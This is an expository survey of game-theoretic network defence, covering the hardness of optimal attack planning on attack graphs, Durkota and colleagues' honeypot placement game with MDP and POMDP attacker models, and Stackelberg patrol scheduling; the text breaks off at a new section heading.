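When steps can fail, even calculating the value of the best plan may be harder than solving a typical problem in NP. Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen (2026) prove in *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* that calculating the lowest expected cost of finding whether a Boolean expression is true is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula rather than finding one. This holds even for expressions without negation, the kind that attack graphs produce. They also show that the calculation needs only polynomial memory, though it may take much longer than polynomial time.

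The best plan can be just as hard to find on graphs without AND nodes. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program and Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation* (2022) considers attacks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Any step may fail or get the attacker caught, and the attacker wants the highest chance of reaching the administrator's account. The paper proves that both the best policy and its value are #P-hard to calculate. This is because the problem includes the special case where the attacker is never caught. The attacker then tries everything, so the value is the probability that at least one complete path works, and calculating that probability is a well-known #P-complete problem.

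### What the hardness results leave open

These results describe the worst case as graphs grow, so they don't imply that any particular company's network is difficult to analyse. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) makes this argument about a related NP-hard problem, in which the defender chooses connections to block. Practical graphs may have features that a program can exploit.

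The shape of a graph can matter more than its size. For AND/OR trees, Greiner and colleagues give a method whose running time is proportional to $d^2(r+1)^d$, where $d$ is the number of nodes with tests directly beneath them and $r is the largest number of tests under any one of these nodes. With $r = 10$, the formula gives about 12,000 for $d = 3$ and about 2.6 trillion for $d = 10$. The method is therefore practical when a few nodes have many tests directly beneath them, but not when many nodes do.

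In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (September 2026) study graphs, which can be large, built by repeatedly joining smaller graphs end to end or side by side. The attacker can switch between routes at any time and retry a failed step until a lockout. Reaching the target after time $T$ is worth $e^{-\lambda T}$, so delay reduces the prize. They prove that the attacker's best policy is always to try the available step with the highest score, and that the scores can be computed in polynomial time. The scores extend the Gittins index, a classic rule for choosing among several uncertain projects.

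Splitting a graph into separate routes can make a planner miss the attacker's best policy. In one example, the attacker can take a slow but certain route or open a door that leads to twenty quick gambles. A planner that treats the gambles as twenty separate routes counts the door twenty times, so it picks the slow route, which is worth 0.082. The best policy opens the door once and is worth 0.177.

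The result does not apply directly to the honeypot game. In Tan and colleagues' model, only the final target has value, and when a route needs several steps, their order is fixed. They note that discounting by time is equivalent to a steady risk of detection during every attempt, whereas a honeypot is a risk only at the first contact with a host type. Actions in distant parts of the graph are therefore linked if they touch the same type, and a separate score for each step leaves out this link.

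Finding the best plan is the same hard problem for the attacker as for the analyst. In the game, the attacker always follows the best plan, but an intruder in a large network may settle for a good one.

### From attack graph to Markov decision process

Durkota and colleagues find the best policy by translating the attack graph into a finite-horizon Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each state has a set of available actions, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. "Finite-horizon" means that the process must end after a limited number of steps.

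In Durkota's version, a state is a pair $(g, \tau)$, where $g$ is what remains of the attack graph and $\tau$ is the set of host types the attacker has already touched. Each action hits a honeypot, succeeds or fails, with the probabilities given earlier. After a success or a failure, the program prunes the graph.

After a success, the program removes the action and the facts it made true, because a fact that is already true no longer restricts anything. The program then removes any other action that has no effects left, and any fact that has no reward and that no remaining action needs.

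When an action fails, the program removes it and checks whether anything else could still make its effects true. If nothing can, it removes those facts, then every action that needs them, and so on along the graph.

In a small example from the thesis, action 1 yields fact X, while action 2 yields both X and Y. Action 3 needs X, and action 4 needs Y. If action 2 succeeds, action 1 is pointless, so only actions 3 and 4 remain. If action 2 fails, action 4 becomes impossible because nothing else can produce Y, so only actions 1 and 3 remain.

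Every attempt removes at least one action, and no action ever returns. An attack on a graph with $N$ actions therefore ends after at most $N$ attempts. This allows the program to work backwards from the end, using

$$V(g,\tau) = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_a\Big[(1-h)\big(p_a(r_a + V(g^+,\tau')) + (1-p_a)V(g^-,\tau')\big) - c_a\Big]\Big\}$$

$g^+$ and $g^-$ are the graphs that remain after success and failure, and $\tau' = \tau \cup \tau_a$ adds the newly touched types. The zero represents stopping. This is the earlier recursion for a fixed policy, except that the program now picks the best action at every point.

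Different sequences of actions often lead to the same state, so the program stores each result and reuses it. In the database network without honeypots, a search that tries every action at every point goes through 55 decision points, but only 10 of them are different, because the attacker faces the same choice at the database however it got in. The number of different states can still be very large. The television company's graph has 61 actions, which allows up to $2^{61}$ sets of remaining actions, or more than two quintillion, although preconditions rule out many of these.

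### Cycles

Attack graphs of real networks often contain cycles. If two machines can connect to each other, an intruder on either one can attack the other. Many methods for attack graphs require graphs without cycles, and some would never finish on a graph that has them.

Durkota argues that the Markov decision process needs no special treatment for cycles, and goes through three cases from earlier work:

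- **No way in.** Each action in the cycle needs a fact that only another action in the cycle can provide. The preconditions never become true, so the attacker never enters.
- **One way in.** The attacker enters through some fact, such as control of A. The action that would bring the attacker back to A now has no effect left, and the program removes it.
- **Several ways in.** An action that leads back to the entry point may also have another, useful effect. The program keeps the action but removes the fact that is already true from its effects.

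All three cases depend on monotonicity, which ensures that the attacker never has to obtain a fact twice. If the defender could regain control of A during the attack, the attacker might have a reason to go round the cycle a second time.

### Which alternative to try first

Suppose two actions, $x$ and $y$, have exactly the same effects, and the attacker can try either of them now. There are no honeypots. Let $V$ be the value of the attack once one of them has succeeded, including any immediate reward, and let $W$ be its value if both have failed. Trying $x$ first, with $y$ in reserve, is worth

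$$U_{xy} = -c_x + p_x V + (1-p_x)\big[-c_y + p_y V + (1-p_y)W\big]$$

Exchanging $x$ and $y$ gives $U_{yx}$. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is the same in either order, so $V$ and $W$ cancel out when we subtract:

$$U_{xy} - U_{yx} = p_x c_y - p_y c_x$$

This is positive exactly when $p_x/c_x > p_y/c_y$. The attacker should therefore start with the action that has the higher ratio of success probability to cost.

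For the two actions against the database, the difference is 0.4 × 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1, which is the gap between the values of 449.6 and 446.5 found earlier. This difference would be the same if the database were worth ten times as much.

For the three ways into the network, the ratios are 0.8/2 = 0.4 for the malicious website, 0.2/5 = 0.04 for the web server and 0.3/8 = 0.0375 for the browser exploit. Ranking them by ratio gives their order in the best policy without any search. The last two ratios are so close that if the browser exploit cost 7 instead of 8, its ratio would be 0.043 and it would come before the web server. Analysts often have to guess these costs, and a small error can change the predicted order.

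For steps that are all required, a similar calculation gives the ratio $(1-p)/c$. The attacker should start with a low-cost step that is likely to fail, because after a failure the attacker can skip the other steps and avoid their cost. Suppose two required steps each cost 5 and succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9. The average cost is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 if the attacker starts with the step less likely to succeed, and 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 if the attacker starts with the other.

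The sibling-class theorem applies these two rules to attack graphs. An OR-sibling class is a set of available actions with exactly the same effects. An AND-sibling class is a set of available actions that must all succeed before some later action is possible, and that don't help to enable anything else. By the theorem, the best policy never tries an action before another member of its class with a higher ratio, where the ratio is $p/c$ in OR classes and $(1-p)/c$ in AND classes. This ordering reduces the 10 different decision points in the database network to 5.

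The theorem doesn't determine which class to start with. Greiner, Hayward and Molloy give an example about a fussy baby who eats only food that is sweet, or that contains milk and either fruit or cereal. Each test costs 1, and the success probabilities are 0.3 for sweetness, 0.8 for milk, 0.2 for fruit and 0.7 for cereal. One plan tests for cereal first, then for milk if the food contains cereal or for sweetness if it doesn't. This plan costs 2.392 on average, compared with 2.428 for the best plan that finishes one branch of the tree before starting another.

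The difference is small here, but they prove that in deeper trees it can grow almost in proportion to the number of tests. Ünlüyurt describes a study of an attacker and a defender that wrongly presented a branch-by-branch method as optimal.

### Extending the proof to attack graphs

Greiner and colleagues proved the theorem in 2006 for AND/OR trees in which every test is available from the start. Attack graphs can have cycles, their actions have preconditions, and the attacker can collect rewards along the way and stop early. The conference paper by Durkota and colleagues refers to an extended version for a formal proof, and Durkota's thesis gives only a sketch that adapts the original argument.

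The sketch is a proof by contradiction that starts with a best policy that tries $x$ before $y$ even though $y$ has the higher ratio. According to the sketch, moving $x$ to just before each attempt at $y$ does not lower the value. Swapping the two then raises it, as in the calculation above, so the original policy was not the best.

The argument requires that the attacker can still carry out the rearranged policy. The members of a sibling class have no unmet preconditions, so the attacker can try them at any point, and cycles elsewhere in the graph make no difference. Rewards count as negative costs. If part of the rearranged policy were not worth its cost, the attacker could stop there and do even better.

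The treatment of rewards is sound for OR classes, because all the members bring the same facts. But the rule for AND classes can fail if one of the required facts has a value of its own. Suppose the attacker needs both $x$ and $y$ to reach a free and certain final step that delivers a prize of 1,000. Each action costs 10. Action $x$ succeeds with probability 0.9 and also brings a separate reward of 100, while $y$ succeeds with probability 0.5 and brings no separate reward. The ratios are 0.01 for $x$ and 0.05 for $y$, so the rule puts $y$ first. But $x$ is worth trying even if $y$ fails, so a failure of $y$ no longer saves the cost of $x$. Starting with $x$ has an expected value of 521, compared with 520 for starting with $y$. The AND rule therefore needs the extra condition that the required facts have no separate value.

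### Why honeypots upset the order

Durkota shows with a small example that the ratio rule can fail when actions may touch a honeypot. Actions $a$ and $b$ yield the same fact, worth 100. Action $a$ always works and costs 10, while $b$ works half the time and costs 1. They touch different host types, and each type has one real host and one honeypot, so each action has a 1/2 chance of ending the attack.

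The ratios are 1/10 = 0.1 for $a$ and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for $b$, so $b$ should come first. But the values of the two orders are

$$U_{ba} = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12 \cdot 100 + \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 \cdot 100 - 10\big)\Big] - 1 = 34$$

$$U_{ab} = \tfrac12 \cdot 100 - 10 = 40$$

Action $b$ doesn't appear in the second calculation because the attacker never needs it. After trying $a$, the attacker has either won the prize or touched a honeypot.

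Without honeypots, the attacker wins the prize with the same probability in either order, and only the cost differs. Starting with $b$ would then be worth 94 and starting with $a$ 90, as the rule predicts. With honeypots, the attacker wins with probability 1/2 if it starts with $a$, but only 3/8 if it starts with $b$. An attacker that hits a honeypot at the first step loses both that step and the chance to use the alternative.

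The best order now also depends on the size of the prize. For a prize of $R$, starting with $a$ is worth $0.5R - 10$ and starting with $b$ is worth $0.375R - 3.5$, so $a$ should come first only if $R$ is more than 52. No ratio of probability to cost can give the right order for every prize. This is also why a single fake PC moved the web server to the front of the attacker's list in the database network.

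Durkota therefore uses the theorem only for actions that cannot touch a honeypot. An action is safe if there are no honeypots of the types it touches, or if the attacker has already reached a real host of each of those types.

Both actions in a comparison have to be safe. If only $b$ could touch a honeypot, starting with $a$ would be worth 90 and starting with $b$ only 46.5, although $b$ still has the higher ratio. The proof sketch also has a gap. Exchanging two neighbouring safe actions is valid, but the sketch also moves an action past others in the plan, and the thesis doesn't separately show that this never lowers the plan's value when some of those others could end the attack.

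### Discarding actions with bounds

A program can also use branch and bound to discard an action without calculating its exact value, if it can show that another choice is at least as good. At each decision point, the program keeps the highest exact value found so far, $M$, which is a lower bound on what the attacker can get. $M$ starts at zero because the attacker can always stop. For each remaining action, the program calculates an upper bound on its value and discards the action if that bound is below $M$.

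To get the upper bound, Durkota and colleagues solve an easier problem in which actions cost nothing and honeypots have no effect. The attacker then loses nothing by trying an action, so the best plan is to try every action. Their program estimates the probability that each rewarded fact becomes true, multiplies it by the reward and adds up the results.

Calculating these probabilities exactly can be hard when routes share facts. The program avoids this problem, and avoids looping through cycles, by keeping each fact as a precondition for only one action and removing it from any others that need it. Removing preconditions can only make the attack easier, so the result is still an upper bound.

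On the database network, the attacker's best policy is worth 395. An attacker who tried everything at no cost would get about 408, the same as the defender's expected loss. The program's bound is higher than both because network access counts as a precondition for only one of the two database actions. The bound is about 420 if the search reaches the database exploit first and about 453 if it reaches password guessing first.

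The program can do better once it has worked out what happens after an action succeeds. Let $U^+$ be the value of the attack after success and $r_a$ the immediate reward. For the action to beat $M$, the value after failure must be more than

$$\frac{M + c_a - p_a(U^+ + r_a)}{1 - p_a}$$

If the upper bound for the failure branch is below this threshold, the program can skip that branch. The formula leaves out the chance of touching a honeypot. This lowers the threshold, so the program may search some branches unnecessarily but never discards one it needs.

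Suppose the program has found that starting with the malicious website is worth 395, and now considers starting with the web server. Success there would be worth 449.6, so the web server is the better start only if the value after failure is more than (395 + 5 − 0.2 × 449.6)/0.8 = 387.6. The true value after failure is 383.1, so the web server is the wrong place to start. However, solving the easier problem exactly gives an upper bound of 395.6, which is too high to rule out the branch, so the program would have to search it. The sibling-class theorem makes that search unnecessary because it rules out the branch immediately.

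Honeypots make the bounds less useful. With one fake database, the value of the best policy falls to 193, but the upper bound doesn't change because it doesn't depend on honeypots. Both methods therefore tend to save less work when the defender places honeypots where they matter most.

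## When the attacker cannot tell which network it faces

An intruder who sees eleven PCs may not know whether the company owns eleven, or owns ten and has added a honeypot. Durkota and colleagues include this uncertainty in the version of the game they presented in 2015 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security. In this version, the defender can use honeypots to mislead the attacker about the network as well as to catch the attacker.

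### Three stages

Chance moves first and draws the real network. As before, $y_t$ is the number of real hosts of type $t$. Each possible network $y$ has probability $\delta(y)$, which represents the attacker's belief about what such an organisation is likely to run. In the paper's first example, the attacker knows the network has a database, a server and a third host, which is equally likely to be another database, another server or a workstation.

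The defender then sees the real network and adds $k$ honeypots, $x_t$ of each type $t$. With one honeypot and three host types, each of the three networks has three possible placements, which gives nine combinations.

Finally, the attacker sees the total number of hosts of each type, $z_t = x_t + y_t$, and chooses an attack policy. Two combinations $(y,x)$ and $(y',x')$ are in the same information set, meaning that the attacker cannot tell them apart, if

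$$x_t + y_t = x'_t + y'_t \quad \text{for every type } t$$

The attacker has to use the same policy for every combination in an information set. The nine combinations in the example form six information sets, three with one combination and three with two. An attacker who sees two databases and two servers, for instance, doesn't know whether the fake is a database or a server.

The payoffs are the same as before, but the defender's strategy is larger because it gives a probability for each placement in every network that chance could have drawn. The attacker knows this strategy but not which network or placement it faces.

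The attacker also learns the totals without risking detection. A real intruder would usually have to scan the network to count the hosts, and the scan would touch honeypots too. The model therefore assumes that the defender ignores this first scan but reacts to any later contact.

### Three networks that can look alike

The 2016 article by Durkota and colleagues has a smaller example. Every network contains a router and a valuable target, and the attacker knows that there are two more hosts, each of type A or type B. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 on a real A host and 0.8 on a real B host. An attacker who succeeds against either type can then reach the target with certainty. The three possible networks are equally likely, and the defender adds two honeypots. The table lists the totals the attacker sees.

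| Real hosts | Two fake A | One fake of each | Two fake B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network 1:** two A | 4 A | 3 A, 1 B | 2 A, 2 B |
| **Network 2:** one A, one B | 3 A, 1 B | 2 A, 2 B | 1 A, 3 B |
| **Network 3:** two B | 2 A, 2 B | 1 A, 3 B | 4 B |

There are five different totals, so the attacker has five information sets. Suppose it sees one A and three B. It must be facing either Network 2 with two fake B hosts or Network 3 with one fake of each type. In the article's solution, the defender chooses the first placement with probability 0.45 when it has Network 2, and the second with probability 0.11 when it has Network 3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Network 2 is

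$$\frac{\frac13 \times 0.45}{\frac13 \times 0.45 + \frac13 \times 0.11} = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.11} \approx 0.8$$

The only A host is therefore real with probability 0.8. Two of the three B hosts are fake in Network 2 and only one is fake in Network 3, so a randomly chosen B host is fake with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The attacker must choose between a host that is probably real but hard to break into and one that is probably fake but easy to break into.

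When the attacker believes it faces Network 2 with probability $\beta = 0.8$, A and B are equally good places to start. If the attacker is willing to try both, the order matters only when one attempt would succeed and the other would touch a honeypot. Starting with A is better in Network 2 if the attack on A works and the chosen B host is fake, which has probability $\beta \times 0.2 \times \frac23$. Starting with B is better in Network 3 if the chosen B host is real and the attack on it works, which has probability $(1-\beta) \times \frac23 \times 0.8$. These probabilities are equal when $\beta = 0.8$.

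For example, if the target is worth 1,000, the penalty for detection is 200 and there are no other penalties, both orders are worth about 205 to the attacker. Durkota and colleagues write that the best defence typically makes the attacker indifferent about which host type to attack first.

### Why randomising now helps

In the earlier game, the attacker learned the actual placement, so the defender gained nothing by randomising. Here the attacker sees only totals, and what it can infer from them depends on how often the defender uses each placement in each network.

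With the same payoffs, the defender's best choice against an attacker who knew the network and the placement would be one fake host of each type in Network 2 and two fake B hosts in Network 3. In either network, the attacker would target a B host, which is fake half the time, and the defender would lose 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 on average.

Now suppose the defender always adds two fake B hosts in Network 2. In Network 3 it adds one fake host of each type a quarter of the time, and two fake B hosts otherwise. An attacker who sees one A host and three B hosts again assigns probability 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 to Network 2. The defender's average loss over the two networks falls from 400 to 357.

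Neither placement would be a good idea if the attacker could recognise it. With two fake B hosts in Network 2, the attacker would know that the A host is real and start there, and the loss would be 413. With one fake of each type in Network 3, the attacker would avoid the A host, and the loss would be 533. The placements work together because the fake A host in Network 3 makes the attacker unsure whether the A host in Network 2 is real.

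### Planning for networks the defender does not have

A defender with Network 2 therefore benefits from what it would have done with Network 3. The television company in the 2016 article is a larger example. Its real network includes a computer labelled "adtv", but the attacker isn't sure that this computer exists. With three honeypots, the best strategy often adds a fake adtv in the possible networks that don't have a real one. An attacker who sees a single adtv then thinks there is a 0.65 probability that it is fake, and attacks the web server instead.

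In the real network, the defender adds a fake adtv with probability 0.75. The attacker then sees two and attacks one, despite a 1/2 chance of touching the fake. With probability 0.25 the defender adds no fake. The real adtv is then unprotected, but the attacker leaves it alone because it suspects that a single adtv is fake.

Even a placement that the defender seldom uses can change the attack. In one case from Durkota and colleagues, the network has three databases, one workstation and one server, and the defender adds a fake workstation and a fake server. The attacker can reach the databases through either a workstation or a server, with the same 1/2 chance of touching a honeypot. It goes through the server, which is worth 2,500, rather than the workstation, which is worth 1,000.

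Another possible network has two databases, two workstations and one server. If the defender adds a fake database and a fake server there, the totals match those in the first network. In the best strategy found, the defender does this with probability 0.037. The chance that a workstation is fake then falls from 0.50 to about 0.48, which is enough to make the attacker switch to the workstation. The defender's expected payoff improves from −600 to −538.

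These strategies need someone to commit to a plan for all the networks. Durkota assumes that a single defender protects every network that chance might draw and minimises the average loss. That could describe a company with many branch offices, but separate owners might not cooperate. In the example with an average loss of 357, the attacker is indifferent between starting with A and starting with B. If it starts with A, the loss is 413 in Network 2 and 300 in Network 3. If it starts with B, the losses are 280 and 433. Either way, one owner loses more than 400, the most it would lose if it planned its own defence.

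Durkota also gives an example with two self-interested owners in which no pair of strategies is stable, because one owner can always gain by changing strategy. He suggests that an insurer could choose the defences for everyone and compensate owners whose networks attract more attacks, but leaves the analysis to future work.

### Planning an attack under uncertainty

The attacker has to find the best policy without knowing which network it is in. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state and has to act on probabilities. The program builds one decision process for each network in the information set, works backwards through all of them together, and weights the values by the attacker's belief.

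The attacker also learns during the attack. Let $\beta_j$ be its current belief in network $j$, and let $P_j(o \mid a)$ be the probability that action $a$ has outcome $o$ in that network. After seeing the outcome, the attacker updates its belief to

$$\beta'_j = \frac{\beta_j\,P_j(o \mid a)}{\sum_i \beta_i\,P_i(o \mid a)}$$

An earlier version of the paper by Durkota and colleagues works through an example of how the attacker updates its beliefs. The attacker sees two databases and two servers, and one of the four is fake. It attacks a server with an exploit that works with probability 0.4 on a real one. If the fake is a server, the attacker has a 0.5 chance of picking the real server, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the fake is a database, it succeeds with probability 0.4. If the two cases were equally likely at the start, a success lowers the probability that the fake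 is a server from 1/2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

A failed exploit would lead to the same belief, since 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) is also 1/3. The exploit works equally well on real servers in both cases, so the attacker learns only from not having touched a honeypot. This also raises the chance of touching a fake database from 1/4 to 1/3.

Because the attacker knows the total number of honeypots, finding a real host of one type makes the other types riskier. This doesn't happen in the earlier game, where the attacker knows the number of honeypots of each type.

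If the attacker doesn't know the probabilities of the networks, it has no single best policy. In that case, Durkota computes a list of every policy that would be best under at least one belief about those probabilities. The list is also useful to the defender, because a rational attacker never needs a policy that isn't on it.

### The exact program

The defender wants the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Finding one is NP-hard in general for games with chance events and hidden information. Here the game tree also grows exponentially with the numbers of host types, hosts and honeypots. A small example with five host types, five real hosts and two honeypots has 225 combinations of network and placement, grouped into 70 information sets. For a small business network with four host types, Durkota and colleagues counted 419,845 valid attack policies.

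The exact method is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The defender's probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1. Each attack policy in each information set has a variable that is 1 if the attacker uses the policy and 0 otherwise. Constraints allow this variable to be 1 only if the policy is a best response. Because the program maximises the defender's payoff, it breaks ties between the attacker's best responses in the defender's favour.

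The 0-or-1 variables are the main difficulty, since the number of ways to set them can double with each new policy, so it helps to discard policies before solving the program. Solving a small linear program for each policy determines whether there is a belief at which that policy is at least as good as all the others. If none exists, removing the policy does not change the solution.

Many of the remaining policies are best only in a tiny range of beliefs. Durkota also drops those whose removal would change either player's payoff by less than a chosen margin. The result is no longer exactly optimal, but the program can calculate a limit on the error.

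### Commitment with signals

A faster method is to suppose that the defender can recommend a policy to the attacker. The defender commits in advance to a rule that links the network, the placement and the recommended policy. The attacker knows the rule and follows the recommendation only if no other policy would be better. Economists call this a commitment to a correlated strategy.

Let $p(y,x,\xi)$ be the probability that chance draws network $y$, the defender chooses placement $x$ and the attacker receives the recommendation $\xi$. With $u_d$ and $u_a$ for the players' payoffs, the problem is

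$$\max_p\ \sum_{y,x,\xi} p(y,x,\xi)\,u_d(y,x,\xi)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{(y,x) \in I} p(y,x,\xi)\,\big[u_a(y,x,\xi) - u_a(y,x,\xi')\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } I, \xi, \xi'$$

$$\sum_{x,\xi} p(y,x,\xi) = \delta(y) \quad \text{for all } y, \qquad p \ge 0$$

The first constraint ensures that the attacker can't gain by replacing the recommended policy $\xi$ with another policy $\xi'$ in the same information set $I$. The second keeps each network's probability at the value set by chance. There are no integer variables, so this is a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time once the policies are listed, though listing them can take a long time.

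The program's value is an upper bound on what the defender can get without signals, because any strong Stackelberg equilibrium satisfies the constraints if the defender always recommends the policy the attacker would choose anyway.

The result can be better because the program may recommend different policies in the same information set, depending on the real network. The attacker can then learn something about which network it faces from the recommendation. In a game with a single payoff table, this freedom doesn't help, since the defender could always use the more profitable recommendation. The defender can't do that here because chance fixes how often each network occurs.

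A real defender cannot send such signals to an intruder. It can still ignore the recommendations, use the placement probabilities from the solution, and calculate how the attacker would respond. The best possible payoff then lies between the resulting payoff and the upper bound. In one case these were −645 and −643, so the strategy was almost optimal.

### Zero-sum versions

Another shortcut is to change the payoffs so that the game becomes zero-sum. The defender then only has to minimise the most the attacker can get, and how the attacker breaks ties doesn't matter. A linear program can solve such a game in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

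Let $R$ be the value of what the attacker captures, $H$ the price of the honeypots and $C$ the attacker's costs. The real payoffs are $-R-H$ for the defender and $R-C$ for the attacker. Durkota and colleagues try four replacements for these payoffs, and in each the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

| Version | Defender's payoff | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-R$ | Honeypots and attack steps are free |
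| 2 | $-R + C$ | Honeypots are free, and the defender gains when the attacker spends |
| 3 | $-R - H$ | Attack steps are free, so the attacker may attack at a loss |
| 4 | $-R - H + C$ | The defender gains when the attacker spends |

Versions 2 and 4 still predict the attacker's response correctly. In version 4 the attacker's payoff is $R + H - C$, but the defender has already paid for the honeypots when the attack begins, so the attacker can't change $H$. These versions get the defender's aims wrong, so the defender may accept a higher risk to its own hosts to make the attack more expensive. In versions 1 and 3 the attacker ignores its own costs, so the attacker's predicted plan may also be wrong. All four versions get closer to the real game as honeypots and attack steps become cheap compared with the value of the hosts.

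The program solves these games without listing every attack policy. It starts with a restricted game that leaves out most of the policies, solves it, finds the attacker's best response to the defender's strategy, and adds that response to the game. It repeats these steps until the best response is already in the game. In a zero-sum game, this method, called a single oracle, stops only at a solution to the full game.

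The same loop can run on the original payoffs, but then it may stop too early. It did so in the case with the rare placement, because the restricted game never included the route through the workstation. The placement that would have steered the attacker onto that route therefore had no benefit in that game.

### Treating the attacker as fully informed

The simplest method assumes that the attacker knows the real network and the number of honeypots of each type. Each network is then a separate copy of the earlier game, and the defender picks the best single placement for each.

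This gives up all deliberate deception. The placements for two networks may happen to produce the same totals, but the program doesn't search for such overlaps or adjust the probabilities to exploit them. In the example with hosts A and B, the program would choose the placements that lose 400 in Networks 2 and 3.

The method is fast, and it doesn't rely on the attacker being confused. A strategy built on deception can do badly against an intruder with inside information, such as a former administrator who knows which hosts are real. Experiments on simulated networks could measure how much harm each mistake does.

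### In what order to attack separate targets

One kind of network has a much simpler best policy. Every host type connects directly to the internet, each has one attack action, and success against one target doesn't help with any other. Suppose for now that the chance $h$ of touching a honeypot is fixed for each target. An action with success probability $p$, cost $c$ and reward $r$ then has an expected immediate gain of

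$$g = p(1-h)r - c$$

The action is worth trying only if $g$ is positive, which means

$$h < 1 - \frac{c}{pr}$$

If $h$ equals this limit, the attacker is indifferent and, under the tie-breaking rule, leaves the target alone. If $h$ is above the limit, the attempt has a negative expected payoff and may also end the attack.

To find the best order, compare two neighbouring actions $i$ and $j$, and let $W$ be the value of whatever the attacker does after both. Only a honeypot ends the attack, so

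$$U_{ij} = g_i + (1-h_i)\big[g_j + (1-h_j)W\big]$$

$$U_{ji} = g_j + (1-h_j)\big[g_i + (1-h_i)W\big]$$

The terms with $W$ cancel when we subtract:

$$U_{ij} - U_{ji} = h_j g_i - h_i g_j$$

If both actions can touch a honeypot, this is positive exactly when $g_i/h_i > g_j/h_j$. The attacker should therefore try the actions in **decreasing** order of

$$\frac{p(1-h)r - c}{h}$$

Durkota and colleagues give the same ratio, but their word "increasing" is a mistake, as the calculation shows. Worthwhile actions with $h = 0$ come first, in any order, because they can't end the attack.

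The ratio compares the gain from an action with the risk of losing everything that follows, so the best order may put a smaller prize first. Suppose target 1 has $p = 0.8$, $r = 1{,}000$, $c = 100$ and $h = 0.5$. Its gain is 300 and its ratio is 600. Target 2 has $p = 0.5$, $r = 300$, $c = 35$ and $h = 0.1$, so its gain is 100 but its ratio is 1,000. Starting with target 2 is worth 100 + 0.9 × 300 = 370, while starting with target 1 is worth 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 350.

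The rule can fail when the attacker is unsure which network it faces, because $h$ then changes during the attack. Suppose the attacker knows that exactly one of two hosts, which are of different types, is fake. Host 1 is the fake with probability 0.6 and host 2 with probability 0.4. Attacks are free and always work on a real host. Host 1 is worth 300 and host 2 is worth 180, so the expected gains are 120 and 108, and the ratios are 200 and 270. Under the rule, the attacker starts with host 2. But if host 2 is real, host 1 must be the fake, so the attacker can never capture both. It should attack host 1, where the expected gain is 120 instead of 108.

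### Whether both sides share the same beliefs

All these calculations assume that the defender and the attacker agree on the probability of each network. This assumption is common in games with hidden information and follows the approach the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Without it, the defender couldn't predict what the attacker would conclude from the totals.

Durkota argues that attackers can estimate the probability of each possible network from similar companies and published research. He adds that small errors by individual attackers matter less than whether their average belief is about right. The 2016 article suggests that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's beliefs could approximate them from how common each kind of network is in practice. The examples here give every possible network the same probability. This is a convenient starting point, but a real intruder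 may think that companies with one database are far more common than companies with three.

The argument about averages is also weaker than it looks, because a small change in the odds can switch the intruder's best response. The rare placement works by lowering the chance of a fake workstation from 0.50 to about 0.48. An intruder who thinks the second network is slightly less common than it is, or who can't judge the odds that finely, may still go through the server, and then the defender gets no benefit from the placement.

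The example with hosts A and B is less sensitive. Suppose the defender uses the strategy with the average loss of 357, but the attacker thinks Network 3 is only half as common as it really is. When the attacker sees one A and three B, it assigns Network 2 a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.8, so it starts with A. Starting with B would have caused the same average loss, so the error doesn't change the defender's average over the two networks. It does change the loss in each network, to 413 in Network 2 and 300 in Network 3.

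## How placing honeypots differs from patrolling

Durkota and colleagues describe their honeypot game as an extension of Stackelberg security games, in which a defender assigns guards, checkpoints or patrols to places that an attacker might strike. The order of play is the same, but the honeypot defender adds fakes instead of guarding the real targets, and the attacker can follow a multi-step plan instead of making a single strike. As a result, the usual advice that guards be unpredictable does not always apply to honeypots.

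### Guards on a schedule

*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes two programs that plan where guards go. The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used one, ARMOR, since August 2007 to decide which roads into the airport get a vehicle checkpoint and which terminals get dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on flights, began limited use of the other, IRIS, in October 2009.

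In both models, the attacker strikes one target, and the payoffs depend only on whether that target has a guard. The defender's strategy therefore comes down to one number for each target, the probability $c_t$ of covering it. In the article's sample payoffs, the attacker gains 30 from a target without a guard and loses 10 at a target with one, so it expects

$$30(1-c_t) - 10c_t = 30 - 40c_t$$

Above a coverage of 3/4, the attack has a negative expected payoff.

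An attacker who watches for a few weeks can learn a fixed schedule and strike wherever the guards aren't, so the programs draw each schedule at random. Jain and colleagues warn against giving every target the same coverage, because this wastes guards on unimportant targets. They also note that people are bad at making up random schedules.

An example in Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), *Stackelberg Security Games*, has two guards and four targets. The best coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which give the attacker an expected payoff of zero at every target. But the defender loses 0.5 on average if the attacker picks the first target and 4.67 if it picks the fourth. The defender can make the attacker prefer the first target by guarding it slightly less.

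Patrols are limited by scheduling as well as by the number of guards. An air marshal can fly only a tour that returns to the home city, and cannot take two flights that overlap. The planner may therefore find coverage probabilities that add up to the right number of marshals but that no mixture of real tours can produce.

### Patrols that need time to move

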